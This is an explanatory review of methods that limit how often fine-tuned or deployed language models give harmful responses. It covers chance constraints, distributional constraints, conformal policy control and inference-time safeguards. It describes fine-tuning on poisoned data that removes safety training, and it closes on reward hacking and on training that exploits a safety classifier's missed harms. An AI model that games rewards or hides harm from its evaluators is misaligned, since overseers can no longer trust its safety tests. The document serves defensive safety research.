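HC-RLHF certifies a model's average harmfulness, so a model can pass its safety test and still give many harmful responses. In September 2026, Entesari and Fazlyab published a method that instead limits the share of responses that are harmful. It applies to supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model to imitate example responses.

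Fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. Entesari and Fazlyab cite earlier research in which ten adversarial examples were enough to remove GPT-3.5's safeguards and ordinary instruction data weakened them. Their method lets a model learn a new task while limiting how much safe behaviour it loses.

### A limit on lost safe behaviour

The developer needs a reference model, π₀, and a safety dataset of prompts with safe responses. For each safe response y to a prompt x, the cost is

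Δ = log π₀(y | x) − log π(y | x)

Δ is positive if fine-tuning has made the safe response less likely. A Δ of 0.1 means the safe response's probability has fallen by about 10%, whatever it was before. The chance constraint allows Δ to exceed τ for at most a fraction α of the examples.

Because that count has no slope to train on, Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp surrogate, which is never below the count, and require

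average of max(0, 1 + β(Δ − τ)) ≤ α

where β sets how steeply the ramp rises.

### The published setting limits an average

In their main experiments, τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 5%. The ramp then simplifies, because 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1) = 10Δ. The constraint becomes

average of max(0, Δ) ≤ 0.005

By Markov's inequality, at most 5% (0.005/0.1) of the examples can then have a Δ above 0.1. The method therefore limits this share by limiting an average. Unlike in an ordinary average, a safe response that becomes more likely counts as zero, so it cannot offset one that becomes less likely.

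This limit is much stricter than the chance constraint it replaces, as three hypothetical outcomes illustrate.

| Outcome of fine-tuning | Share with Δ above 0.1 | Average of max(0, Δ) | Meets the 5% limit | Meets the ramp constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of examples lose 0.12, the rest lose nothing | 4% | 0.0048 | Yes | Yes |
| Every example loses 0.01 | 0% | 0.01 | Yes | No |
| 1% of examples lose 1, the rest lose nothing | 1% | 0.01 | Yes | No |

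In the second outcome, every safe response keeps 99% of its original probability, yet the total loss is twice what the ramp constraint allows. A developer might well want to rule out the third outcome. A plain chance constraint ignores the size of violations, whereas the ramp constraint allows at most 0.5% of examples to have a loss of 1 or more.

At the published setting, the ramp in Entesari and Fazlyab's method has the same slope for every positive Δ, so an example that has lost 0.001 affects the direction of training as much as one that has lost 1. The method therefore does not emphasise examples near or above the threshold at this setting, although Entesari and Fazlyab describe it as doing so.

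Peng, Guo and colleagues use a similar constraint in reinforcement learning. They require max(0, C) to average zero over the model's own responses, where C is the cost of a response. By the end of training, only a few responses per batch were still unsafe, compared with about a third under Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost.

### Correcting the gradient

Let g be the average of the ramp minus α, so that the constraint is g ≤ 0, and let L be the loss on the new task. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the model's parameters in the direction −∇L, which reduces L fastest. Entesari and Fazlyab look for the closest direction d to this that also satisfies

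∇g · d ≤ −κg

The left side is how fast g would rise. If g is negative, the model is within the limit and g may rise, but more slowly as it approaches zero. At zero g may not rise, and above zero it must fall. The constant κ sets how fast g may rise or must fall.

The solution has a simple formula:

d = −∇L − λ*∇g, with λ* = max(0, (κg − ∇g · ∇L) / ‖∇g‖²)

If ordinary fine-tuning already satisfies the condition, λ* is zero and the step is unchanged. Otherwise, the formula subtracts just enough of ∇g to satisfy it. For example, if ordinary fine-tuning would raise g at a rate of 0.4 and the limit is 0.1, the correction reduces the rate by 0.3.

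The number λ* works like a Lagrange multiplier, but the training code recalculates it at every step from the current gradients. A multiplier in dual ascent depends on past violations, so it reacts late.

In the answer-or-refuse example without a KL term, the reward is p, the probability of answering a risky request, and the limit is p ≤ 0.1. Dual ascent cycled forever between answering everything and refusing everything. But with the gradient correction, κ = 10 and a start at p = 0, the formula gives λ* = 10p, so p rises at a speed of 1 − 10p. It slows down as it approaches 0.1 and stops there, with λ* at its optimal value of 1.

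In general, the two methods are designed to reach the same solutions, although they get there differently. *Control Barrier Function Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming* (2022) proves that, for a correction of this type, the resting points are exactly the critical points of the constrained problem. At such a point d is zero, so −∇L = λ*∇g, which a correct Lagrange multiplier must also satisfy.

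The guarantee of staying within the limit throughout training holds only for very small steps and exact values of g and its gradient. In the experiments, each correction used ten safety examples. The published setting allows their positive losses to total at most 0.05, so a single example with a loss of 0.06 triggers a correction even if the whole dataset is well within the limit. Another batch might miss a real violation. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer to g to allow for such errors.

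They also set κ to the inverse of the learning rate. A single step then changes g by at most about −g, so it can use up all the remaining slack but must undo any violation at once. This calculation assumes plain gradient steps. The experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for each parameter, so the actual steps may not satisfy the condition.

The correction roughly doubles the time per training step, from 137 to 282 milliseconds on Qwen-3.5-4B, because it needs a separate gradient for the constraint. To avoid this, Entesari and Fazlyab also tried a multiplier method from *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025), which they co-wrote. The method alternates one gradient step on the model with one on λ, and takes about as long per step as a fixed penalty.

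| Task | Harmful responses, correction | Harmful responses, multiplier | Accuracy, correction | Accuracy, multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 31.7% | 31.1% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| AG News | 32.4% | 34.6% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| GSM8K | 30.3% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 15.5% |

The tasks are classifying film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), sorting news stories into four topics (AG News) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). The two methods differ greatly in harm only on GSM8K, where both left the model less accurate than the 17% it scored before fine-tuning. On the two classification tasks, the multiplier, which needs less computation, did about as well.

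### Tests with poisoned data

Entesari and Fazlyab tested their method against deliberate attacks. They first trained each model on 5,000 safe responses from BeaverTails to produce the "aligned" reference model. They then fine-tuned that model for 20 passes over 1,000 examples, half from the new task and half harmful responses to harmful prompts. They used the same 5,000 safe responses as the safety dataset for the constraint.

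Afterwards, each model answered 700 harmful prompts from a separate part of BeaverTails. A moderation model estimated the probability that each response was harmful in each of several categories, and a response counted as harmful if the highest estimate was above 40%. The results for Qwen-3.5-4B, averaged over three runs for each fine-tuning method, were:

| Model | Harmful responses, SST-2 | Accuracy, SST-2 | Harmful responses, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K |
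|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Chance-constrained fine-tuning | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |
| SafeLoRA | 36.3% | 95.2% | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| AsFT | 37.1% | 95.2% | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| SafeGrad | 44.5% | 96.7% | 49.5% | 54.2% |

SafeLoRA edits the model after fine-tuning to keep only changes that fit its safety training. AsFT penalises changes that point away from the safety training, and SafeGrad adjusts the task gradient where it conflicts with a safety gradient.

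On SST-2, the chance-constrained model kept the safety of the aligned model and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy compared with plain fine-tuning. Its harmful-response rate rose only from 31.1% to 34.0% when a stronger attack increased the harmful share of the data from 5% to 50%, while the rate under plain fine-tuning rose from 42.5% to 54.6%.

On GSM8K, which was much harder, the constraint kept harm close to the aligned model's level, but accuracy was 37 points lower than with plain fine-tuning and varied widely between runs. Models fine-tuned with SafeLoRA or AsFT were about as safe but learned no maths.

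Resisting harmful data explains only part of the accuracy loss. When 5% of the data was harmful, chance-constrained fine-tuning reached 39.5% accuracy with 38.6% harmful responses, while SafeGrad reached 62.3% accuracy with 41.5% harmful responses. Many developers would prefer SafeGrad's result. The constraint probably also blocks some harmless learning, because it limits any change that makes the stored safe responses less likely, even a change in writing style.

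Other defences also did as well as the chance-constrained model or better on the larger Qwen-3.5-9B. With SST-2, SafeLoRA and AsFT had slightly fewer harmful responses (53.1% and 52.9%, against 53.9%) and slightly higher accuracy, although these differences are within the variation between runs. With GSM8K, SafeLoRA had fewer harmful responses (50.1% against 54.8%) but lower accuracy (25.8% against 32.5%). This fits Entesari and Fazlyab's argument that the baselines with less harm on GSM8K achieved it only by sacrificing accuracy.

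### How a 5% limit coexists with a 34% harm rate

The 5% limit applies to the share of stored safe responses that become noticeably less likely than they were under the reference model, so a 34% harmful-response rate does not break it. If the reference model gives harmful responses to 35% of test prompts, a model that behaves identically has a Δ of zero on every example and satisfies the constraint.

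The quality of the reference model therefore matters a great deal, and in these experiments it was often poor. Training on the 5,000 safe responses lowered the harmful-response rate of Qwen-3.5-4B from 43.0% to 35.0%, but raised that of Qwen-3.5-9B from 43.4% to 54.6% and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 55.3% to 78.6%. The chance-constrained method then held Llama's rate between 77.6% and 79.4%, close to the reference model's rate and well above the original model's.

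The cost also does not directly measure what the model writes. A particular 100-token refusal may have a probability of one in 10²⁰. In principle, fine-tuning could leave that probability unchanged while turning most of the model's other refusals into harmful answers. In practice, the cost and the model's responses are loosely related, since otherwise the method would not have worked.

Entesari and Fazlyab also tested their constraint on a model trained with another defence, Antibody, whose safety-training stage had lowered Qwen-3.5-4B's harmful-response rate to 20.4%. When they used that model as the reference and fine-tuned it on poisoned SST-2 data with their constraint, the rate rose to 37.8%. Antibody's own fine-tuning stage kept it to 27.3%, but with lower accuracy. On GSM8K, the chance-constrained method had the lower rate, 34.7% compared with 51.9% for Antibody. Entesari and Fazlyab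 conclude that the likelihood of the stored responses doesn't fully capture the extra safety from Antibody's safety training, and add that this reference model may need a smaller τ.

Changing the constraint had little effect on harm. Varying α from 1% to 20% on SST-2 kept the harmful-response rate between 30.0% and 32.0%. With β = 1 instead of 10, the ramp gives each example a value of 0.9 before fine-tuning begins, so the model can satisfy the constraint only by making safe responses much more likely. The rate was still 30.3%. This low sensitivity makes the method easy to tune, but it also means that a developer cannot use α to choose how often the model responds harmfully.

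The method also has no δ. The constraint covers the 5,000 training examples, and the results don't include a confidence bound for new examples or the share of the 5,000 that lost more than τ. A developer could add a safety test on held-out examples, as Chittepu and colleagues did in HC-RLHF. If none of 59 fresh examples had a Δ above τ, the test would support the 5% limit with 95% confidence, but that limit would still apply to lost likelihood rather than harmful responses. The 700 test prompts would support a 5% limit on harmful responses, with the same confidence, only if the model gave at most 25 harmful responses, and it gave about 238.

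Entesari and Fazlyab propose, as future work, scoring the model's own responses. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) comes close to this for models that take images and text as input. A scorer estimates the probability that a response gives real help with a harmful request, and training limits the average of these estimates on harmful prompts. If the estimates are accurate on average, this also limits the expected share of harmful responses, with no step function to smooth. A second limit, on the average probability of refusing a harmless request, prevents the model from satisfying the first by refusing everything.

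### Comparing whole cost distributions

RAD, which Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues published in March 2026, compares a model's costs, rank by rank, with those of a reference model (the model before reinforcement learning), and uses no threshold τ. Let Q(q) be the cost that a fraction q of responses do not exceed, so that Q(0.9) is the 90th percentile. First-order stochastic dominance would require Q_new(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) at every q.

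RAD's looser constraint is

A = ∫ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ 10

where A is the total improvement over all the ranks at which the new model is better.

### Why RAD's constraint does not certify dominance

Let B be the total deterioration at the ranks where the new model is worse. Dominance requires B to be zero, but the constraint doesn't limit B. The average cost falls by A − B, so it rises if B is larger than A. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, while 80% of the new model's responses have a cost of −12.5 and the other 20% have a cost of 75. Then A is 10, which satisfies the constraint, but B is 15, so the average cost rises by 5.

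RAD's constraint is looser than a limit on average cost. If the average falls by at least 10, then A − B is at least 10, so A must be too. Every policy that satisfies the average limit therefore satisfies RAD's constraint, but some policies, like the one above, satisfy RAD's constraint and break the average limit. When B is zero, the two constraints are the same.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that A alone does not certify dominance, and their guarantees of lower risk apply only if B is zero. B usually shrinks during training, but the constraint does not push it towards zero. At a rank where the new model is worse, max(0, Q_ref − Q_new) is flat, so that rank adds almost nothing to the training signal. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024), an earlier paper that applies dominance to rewards, minimises violations of dominance directly. Adding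 a similar limit on B would bring RAD closer to its stated goal.

### Optimal transport and risk weights

RAD calculates A using optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another at the lowest total transport cost. Suppose two responses from the new model have costs of 1 and 5, and two from the reference model have costs of 4 and 6. Pairing them by rank gives improvements of 3 and 1, with an average of 2. The other pairing gives 5 and 0, with an average of 2.5, because an increase in cost counts as 0. Pairing by rank always gives the lowest average, so solving the transport problem gives A.

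Sorting the costs would give the same value, but the slope of that value changes abruptly wherever a cost crosses the one it is paired with. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues therefore add an entropy term that spreads each pairing over several partners. Sinkhorn iteration, a standard procedure, solves this smoother problem by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table of pairings. The solution shows how much A would change if each percentile of the new model's costs moved slightly. REINFORCE then gives each response a bonus that depends on how many of these percentiles are at or above its cost. A Lagrange multiplier scales the bonus.

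A developer can also give some ranks more weight than others. The weighted average of the costs is called a spectral risk measure if the weights never fall as the cost rises. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and putting all the weight on the worst 10% gives CVaR. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several weightings and compared the results with Safe RLHF, whose average cost was limited to −10. The table includes a test on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, where GPT-4o-mini judged which response was less harmful.

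| RAD weighting | Weight on the median cost | Weight on the highest cost | Safe responses | HarmBench: less harmful than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Power | 0.75 | 3 | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 0.7 | 3.2 | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Worst 10% only (CVaR) | 0 | 10 | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |

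Safe RLHF's responses were safe 93% of the time, so RAD with equal weights did no better. We would expect this if B had shrunk to almost nothing, because the two constraints would then be identical. The improvement seems to come from weighting the tail, which a developer could also do by limiting CVaR directly.

Comparisons between RAD and Safe RLHF are also harder to interpret than comparisons among RAD versions, because Safe RLHF used PPO and all the RAD versions used REINFORCE. Among the RAD versions, the share of safe responses rose with the weight on the highest costs. However, the version that focused on the worst 10% achieved about 92% of Safe RLHF's reduction in average cost, and its responses scored lower for helpfulness.

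Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues also tried putting nearly all the weight around the 90th percentile. This version is the most like a chance constraint, because limiting the 90th percentile limits how often costs exceed a threshold, with α = 10%. It did worst, with 88% safe responses on average and large differences between its three training runs. It also reduced average cost only about half as much as Safe RLHF did. A single percentile provides little training signal, since most responses are far from it.

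### A constraint for every example

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, object to chance constraints because they ignore how severe each violation is, so a few can be arbitrarily bad. They instead set a limit for every training example, which corresponds to α = 0 on the training data.

In the safety experiment, the model's probability of refusing must be at least a set minimum on every unsafe prompt and at most a set maximum on every safe prompt. Within these limits, the model stays as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe reference model. Each prompt has its own Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the model violates the limit for that prompt. A single multiplier on the average refusal probability would give equal weight to unsafe prompts that the model already refuses and those it still answers.

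The method also adds a squared penalty on violations, known as an augmented Lagrangian, because a neural network's training problem can have solutions that can't be found with ordinary multipliers alone. Some limits may be impossible to meet, for instance when an example has the wrong label, so an optional relaxation lets each example exceed its limit with a penalty that grows with the square of the excess.

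A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with the method refused 100% of held-out unsafe prompts, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Training with limits on averages achieved the same refusal rate but reduced the win rate by 9%. The average violation among the worst 5% of test examples was 0.09 with the method, compared with 0.31 with limits on averages and 0.32 with a fixed penalty.

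In a separate experiment on ranking search results, Hounie and colleagues tried tightening the average limit and raising the fixed penalty instead, but the largest violations remained.

Enforcing a limit on every training example does not guarantee that every future response will meet it. The multipliers exist only for training examples, and Hounie and colleagues leave bounds for new data to future work. On a different set of prompts, a cost model classified 96% of the language model's responses as harmless. That is a good result for this model, but the violation rate is still about 4%, even though the method allows no violations in training.

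### Training on the worst responses

A developer can also drop the limit and train the model to improve its worst responses. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, maximise the average KL-adjusted reward of the worst fraction α of responses to each prompt. Here α sets the share of responses that are averaged and does not limit violations.

Earlier methods of this kind needed a separate model for each fraction. Liu, Wu and colleagues train one model on fractions from 10% to 90% and give it the chosen fraction as an input. A small network turns the fraction into weights for five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers. They tested the method mostly on Pythia-70M, which is tiny by current standards, and ran some experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

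The adjustable model's average safety score on its worst 20% of responses was 8.54, although it had not been trained for that fraction. A model trained specifically for that fraction scored 8.58, and the original model scored −2.83. One adjustable model can therefore replace several models that are each trained for a single fraction.

For safety, however, the adjustment made little difference. A fixed model trained on the worst 10% of responses scored within 0.06 of the adjustable one at all four unseen fractions, well within the variation between runs. This cautious model also scored nearly as well on average as models trained for average performance, so there was little reason to choose a less cautious setting. The adjustment helped more in generating positive film reviews, where the fixed model trained on the worst 10% scored 0.79 on the worst 80% of responses and the adjustable one scored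 0.90.

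## Adjusting a trained model to a risk limit at deployment

The adjustable model of Liu, Wu and colleagues lets a developer change how cautious it is after training, but sets no limit on how often it causes harm. Some newer methods set such a limit at deployment without changing the model's weights. They blend a new policy with an older, safer one, test the model on each prompt before answering, or track a harm budget while the model writes.

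### Blending a new policy with a safe one

Suppose a chatbot has an acceptable record, and its developer has trained a more helpful version that no user has tried. A Seldonian safety test can only accept or reject the new version. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues instead deploy a policy between the old and new versions, and use the old version's data to decide how far to move towards the new one.

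The blend limits how much more likely any response can become. With c as the cap on the ratio between the two policies, it is

π_c(y | x) = min(π_new(y | x), c · π_safe(y | x)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. (The paper writes β for the cap.) Here is an example with three possible responses and c = 2:

| Response | Safe policy | New policy | Ratio | After capping | Blend |
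|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 10% | 0.125 | 10% | 20% |
| Detailed | 18% | 60% | 3.3 | 36% | 72% |
| Reckless | 2% | 30% | 15 | 4% | 8% |

If only the reckless response is harmful, the blend has a violation rate of 8%, compared with 2% for the safe policy and 30% for the new one. It also gives the detailed response more often than either policy, because the cap cuts the reckless response much more than the detailed one. The blend is identical to the safe policy at c = 0.125 and to the new one at c = 15.

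A language model has too many possible responses to compute Z(x), but rejection sampling does not require it. The system drafts a response with the new policy and keeps it with probability min(1, c · π_safe/π_new). Otherwise it discards the draft and tries again. In the example, it keeps every cautious draft, 60% of detailed drafts and 13% of reckless ones, so it needs two drafts per answer on average. It could also draft with the safe policy, which would take four drafts here but is more efficient when the cap is low.

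Rejection sampling can require many drafts when responses are long. If a typical draft is 1,000 times as likely under the new policy as under the safe one, a cap of 10 on that ratio means keeping only one draft in 100. Prinster and colleagues also describe a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which compares each draft with the previous accepted one. It can work where rejection sampling is impractical, but its samples approach the right distribution only gradually.

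### Choosing the cap from old data

The developer starts with responses from the safe policy, each labelled harmful or harmless, and reweights them by importance sampling to estimate the blend's violation rate. With c = 2, each cautious response has a weight of 0.25 (20% divided by 80%), and each detailed or reckless response has a weight of 4.

Picking the highest cap whose estimate looks safe would favour estimates that are too low by chance. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2024, guards against this by adding an imaginary response with the worst possible loss. In the blended version, this response also gets the largest possible weight, w_max. If W is the total weight of all the real responses and W_harm the total weight of the harmful ones, a cap passes when

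(W_harm + w_max) / (W + w_max) ≤ α

With 1,000 responses in exactly the expected proportions, the estimate for c = 2 is 84/1,004, or 8.4%, which is below a limit of 10%. With 100 responses, the estimate is 12/104, or 11.5%, which exceeds it.

The search starts at the most cautious cap and raises it until the estimate exceeds α. In the example, it stops at about 3.7 with 1,000 responses and at 1.1 with 100. The resulting violation rates are 9.6% and 6.9%, so a small dataset makes the system somewhat less helpful. For a limit of 1%, even the safe policy can't pass unless the developer has at least 99 responses, all harmless. If no cap passes, the system uses the safe policy.

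### When more caution means more harm

Ordinary conformal risk control assumes that a more cautious setting never increases the loss (monotonicity). The blend can break this assumption. If the detailed response in the example were the harmful one, the violation rate would rise from 18% to 78% as the cap increased from 0.125 to 3.3, then fall to 60% at a cap of 15.

The proof compares the developer's setting with the one a developer would choose if the next case's loss were already known. The developer's setting is at least as cautious because it is chosen using an imaginary worst-case loss for the next case. The monotonicity assumption ensures that this extra caution does not increase the loss, as it otherwise could, so the limit holds on average.

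Prinster and colleagues construct an example in which searching from cautious to bold does not solve the problem. With a limit of 10% and a largest possible loss of 15%, three equally likely cases have these losses:

| Case | Boldest setting | Second boldest | Third boldest | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 7.5% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 7.5% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 7.5% | 0% | 15% | 0% |

Every setting has an average loss of 10% or less. But if B and C are the calibration data and A comes next, the method chooses the boldest setting, where A's loss is 15%. If B comes next, it chooses the second boldest, and if C comes next, the third boldest. The loss is 15% every time. This happens because the choice depends on which case is missing from the calibration data, and here the missing case always has the highest loss under the chosen setting.

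To rule this out, the theorem for blended policies requires stability: replacing one calibration response must not change the chosen cap much. If ε is the average relative change in the cap and losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε

With an intended limit of α = 10% and ε = 1%, the bound is 10.9%. With α = 1% and the same ε, the bound is about 2%, twice the intended limit. Strict limits therefore require a much more stable choice of cap.

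The theorem also requires the policy to change smoothly with the setting, and capping the ratio ensures this. Raising the cap by 1% changes the probability of any response by at most 1%. When a threshold changes the loss directly, smoothness depends on the data, and the developer may not be able to check it.

### Average risk is not confidence

The guarantee limits the loss on the next response, averaged over prompts, responses and random draws of calibration data. Over repeated calibrations, the average violation rate is therefore at most α plus the stability term. Unlike a high-confidence constraint, the guarantee does not limit how often calibration produces a policy whose violation rate exceeds α.

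Suppose calibration gives a violation rate of 0.5% in nine out of ten draws and 5.5% in the tenth. The average is 1%, which satisfies α = 1%, but one deployment in ten has a violation rate over five times the limit. A high-confidence constraint with δ = 5% would not allow this. But it would allow an always harmful policy in 4% of draws, which a 1% limit on the average rules out.

By Markov's inequality, calibrating to an average harm rate of 0.05% would also ensure a rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, ignoring the stability term. That takes at least 1,999 harmless calibration responses. It usually takes fewer responses to calibrate to a less strict limit and then run a safety test on the blend, which the blend can pass with 299 harmless responses.

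The theorem also assumes that the safe policy meets the limit and that the developer uses exact weights. After several rounds of deployment, computing the exact weights requires summing over every order in which the data could have arrived, which is impractical. In the experiments, Prinster and colleagues instead treat the data as coming from a mixture of all past policies and estimate the largest weight from samples. The results therefore test an approximation that the theorem does not cover.

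### Medical claims, data selection and molecule design

The medical experiment tests the generalised form of conformal risk control, not the blending of policies. It uses about 4,850 health questions answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4o split each answer into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo checked each claim against a reference answer. The method removes claims whose confidence scores fall below a threshold, to limit the average share of false claims among those that remain.

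A stricter threshold can increase the share of claims that are false, so this loss is not monotonic. For example, if one of an answer's three claims is false, removing a true claim raises the false share from 33% to 50%.

Across 25 random splits of the data and 20 limits from 0.5% to 10%, the method kept the share of false claims at or below the limit. It retained at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. The first alternative, Learn Then Test, gives a guarantee with confidence 1 − δ, and part of its lower retention is due to this stronger guarantee. The second applies ordinary conformal risk control after replacing each answer's loss with the worst loss at any stricter threshold.

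The other experiments do blend policies. In active learning, a model selects which data to learn from next. The new policy tended to select records for which the model's predictions were uncertain, often atypical ones that the researchers had marked as likely violations. The method started with 48 records and added ten more, one at a time. It kept violations to the 20% limit on all three datasets (robot arm movements, aircraft wing noise and use of medical care). Prediction error still fell, and in some cases ended lower than without the limit.

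The biomolecular task is also synthetic. A language model with 14 million parameters edits sequences of 32 tokens to include certain patterns, and a sequence is invalid if it contains a forbidden pair of neighbouring tokens. The researchers trained the safe policy on improvements found by a genetic algorithm, then refined it over 20 rounds of preference training. Without a limit on invalid sequences, their share soon rose above 80%. Limits above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Limits this loose are useful for efficiency, but they allow too many invalid outputs to serve as safety limits.

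Another test resembles the search for a penalty weight. A standard method for optimisation under unknown constraints exceeded a 40% violation limit at all three sampling temperatures tried. Adding conformal policy control brought the violation rate well below 40% each time, with similar or better reward. None of these experiments used the blend to control harmful responses from a chatbot.

### Testing the model on every prompt

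Chance-constrained inference does not need an older policy. In *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Mohandas (2026) uses a chance constraint to limit the rate of hallucinations (fluent but false answers) among accepted answers, which are the ones users see.

Confidence scores alone cannot enforce this limit. If a model hallucinates 10% of the time and is equally confident in its true and false answers, any confidence threshold accepts all of them or none. Mohandas instead has the model answer the same prompt repeatedly while an automatic verifier marks each answer as valid or invalid. After n answers with an observed violation rate r, the margin of error is

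m = √(ln(2 · log₂(2n) / δ) / (2n))

If r + m is at most α, the system generates one more answer and shows it to the user. If r − m is above α, or the system reaches its maximum number of samples, it abstains. The margins are meant to form a confidence sequence, so the system can stop sampling as soon as either inequality holds. δ applies to the decision about one prompt, and the samples must be independent.

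Strict limits require too many samples to be practical. With δ = 5%, certifying a 1% limit requires about 32,300 answers to a single prompt, all of them valid. With 40 samples, the most used in the experiments, the test cannot certify any limit below 26%.

The experiments used LLaMA-3.3-70B with a limit of 40%. The system accepted all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, many of which had no knowable answer. The verifier found no violations among the accepted answers. However, the published formula requires at least 17 samples to accept a prompt and at least 7 to reject one, while the reported averages were 9.3 for easy questions and 6.1 for hard ones. The results therefore do not show how the published test performs.

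A simpler way to use the verifier would be to show the user one of the several answers that have already passed it. This would usually be safer and take fewer samples than the current approach, which generates a new answer and shows it unchecked. Repeated testing is more useful for identifying questions that the model should not answer at all.

### Almost-sure limits while the model writes

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) aims for a risk limit of α = 0. Its method, InferenceGuard, adds the remaining safety budget to the state, as Sauté RL does, and assigns an infinite penalty to any response that uses up the budget. The paper proves that if the best policy has a finite expected penalty, it stays within the budget with probability one. This is almost true by definition, because any policy with a positive chance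 of failure has an infinite expected penalty. The theorem does not show that a practical search will find a safe policy.

InferenceGuard searches by generating several short continuations at a time and keeping the most promising. A small added network, the critic, predicts from the language model's internal activations whether a partial response will stay within the budget. With a budget of 10, 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's responses stayed within it, so the "almost sure" method still had a violation rate of about 9%. For Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training, 100% of responses stayed within the budget. The same kind of cost model guided the search and evaluated the results, so even the 100% figure covers only harm as measured by that kind of model.

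### Costs compared with retraining

| Method | Needed in advance | Extra work per answer | If the limit is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal policy control | Safe policy and labelled responses from it | Discarded drafts | Uses the safe policy |
| Chance-constrained inference | Automatic verifier | Repeated answers to the same prompt | Gives no answer |
| InferenceGuard | Cost model, usually a trained critic | Several candidate continuations at each stage | May still exceed the budget |
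| Constrained retraining with a safety test | Cost model, training run and test data | None | Keeps the old model |

Retraining requires extra computation once, while the other methods add computation to every answer. The other methods suit a developer who cannot change the model's weights or who needs different limits for different customers. With conformal policy control, changing the risk limit α only requires another search over the stored data, whereas constrained training usually requires another training run.

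Of the three deployment methods, only conformal policy control can work without a harm judge or cost model while answering, but it depends heavily on the safe policy. If that policy almost never gives a certain kind of useful answer, a low cap will keep such answers rare, however good they are.

Retraining can reduce these drawbacks. In the three-response example, a retrained policy that gave the reckless response 5% of the time and the detailed one 85% would meet the 10% limit without a cap, and the system would not have to discard any drafts.

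## What the guarantees assume and how far they reach in practice

Suppose a chatbot passes a safety test with α = 1% and δ = 5%. The test used single questions from last month's users, and a classifier labelled the responses. The developer can say with 95% confidence that the classifier would flag at most 1% of the chatbot's answers to such questions. How often the chatbot harms people also depends on the harms the classifier misses, what users ask next month, and what happens later in a conversation. Most of these problems also affect models trained with a penalty.

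### Harms that the classifier misses

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, relate the share of responses that a classifier flags to the true violation rate, r. In simpler notation, the formula is

flagged share = h · r + f · (1 − r)

where h is the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags and f is the share of harmless ones. If the classifier misses 30% of harmful responses and raises no false alarms, a flagged share of 1% means a true violation rate of 1.43%. The developer can compensate by setting a stricter limit on flagged responses, which takes more test cases.

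| Harmful responses missed | True violation rate if 1% are flagged | Cases without a flag needed for a true limit of 1%, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 299 |
| 30% | 1.43% | 427 |
| 50% | 2% | 598 |
| 90% | 10% | 2,995 |

False alarms do not invalidate the stricter limit, but they can make a safe model exceed it. If the classifier flags 2% of harmless responses, even a model that never responds harmfully will probably exceed a 1% limit on flagged responses.

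Feng and colleagues correct for both kinds of error. People label a small set of responses, and the developer uses those labels to estimate h and f. The classifier then labels a much larger set, and the pass mark for that set allows for the uncertainty in both estimates.

This works poorly when the limit is strict. Suppose people label 990 harmless responses and 10 harmful ones, and the classifier flags 2% of the harmless and 70% of the harmful. It would then flag 2.7% of the responses from a model with a true violation rate of 1%. With 100,000 classifier labels and δ = 5%, a model passes only if the classifier flags less than about 1.9% of its responses. The classifier would flag about 2% of a perfectly safe model's responses, so that model would fail more often than not. If people instead labelled 1,000 of its responses and the developer applied an ordinary binomial test, the model would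 always pass. Feng and colleagues illustrate their method with a limit of 25%, where a good enough classifier does make the test more powerful.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combine the same two kinds of labels to estimate a model's true success or failure rate. These methods suit a developer who wants to know roughly how often a model fails but has far more responses than people can read.

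### Training that exploits the score's errors

The classifier's error rates must hold for the final model's responses, because training can change those rates. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are harmful and the classifier misses 30% of those. If training replaces every flagged response with a harmless one, about 3% of responses are still harmful, and the classifier misses all of them. The model would then pass a test of any size that relied on the same classifier.

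Reward models have a similar weakness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how a model's score on a learned reward keeps rising while the quality of its responses levels off and then falls. According to the survey, the gap between score and quality grows predictably with the strength of the optimisation and can appear before the first pass through the training data is complete.

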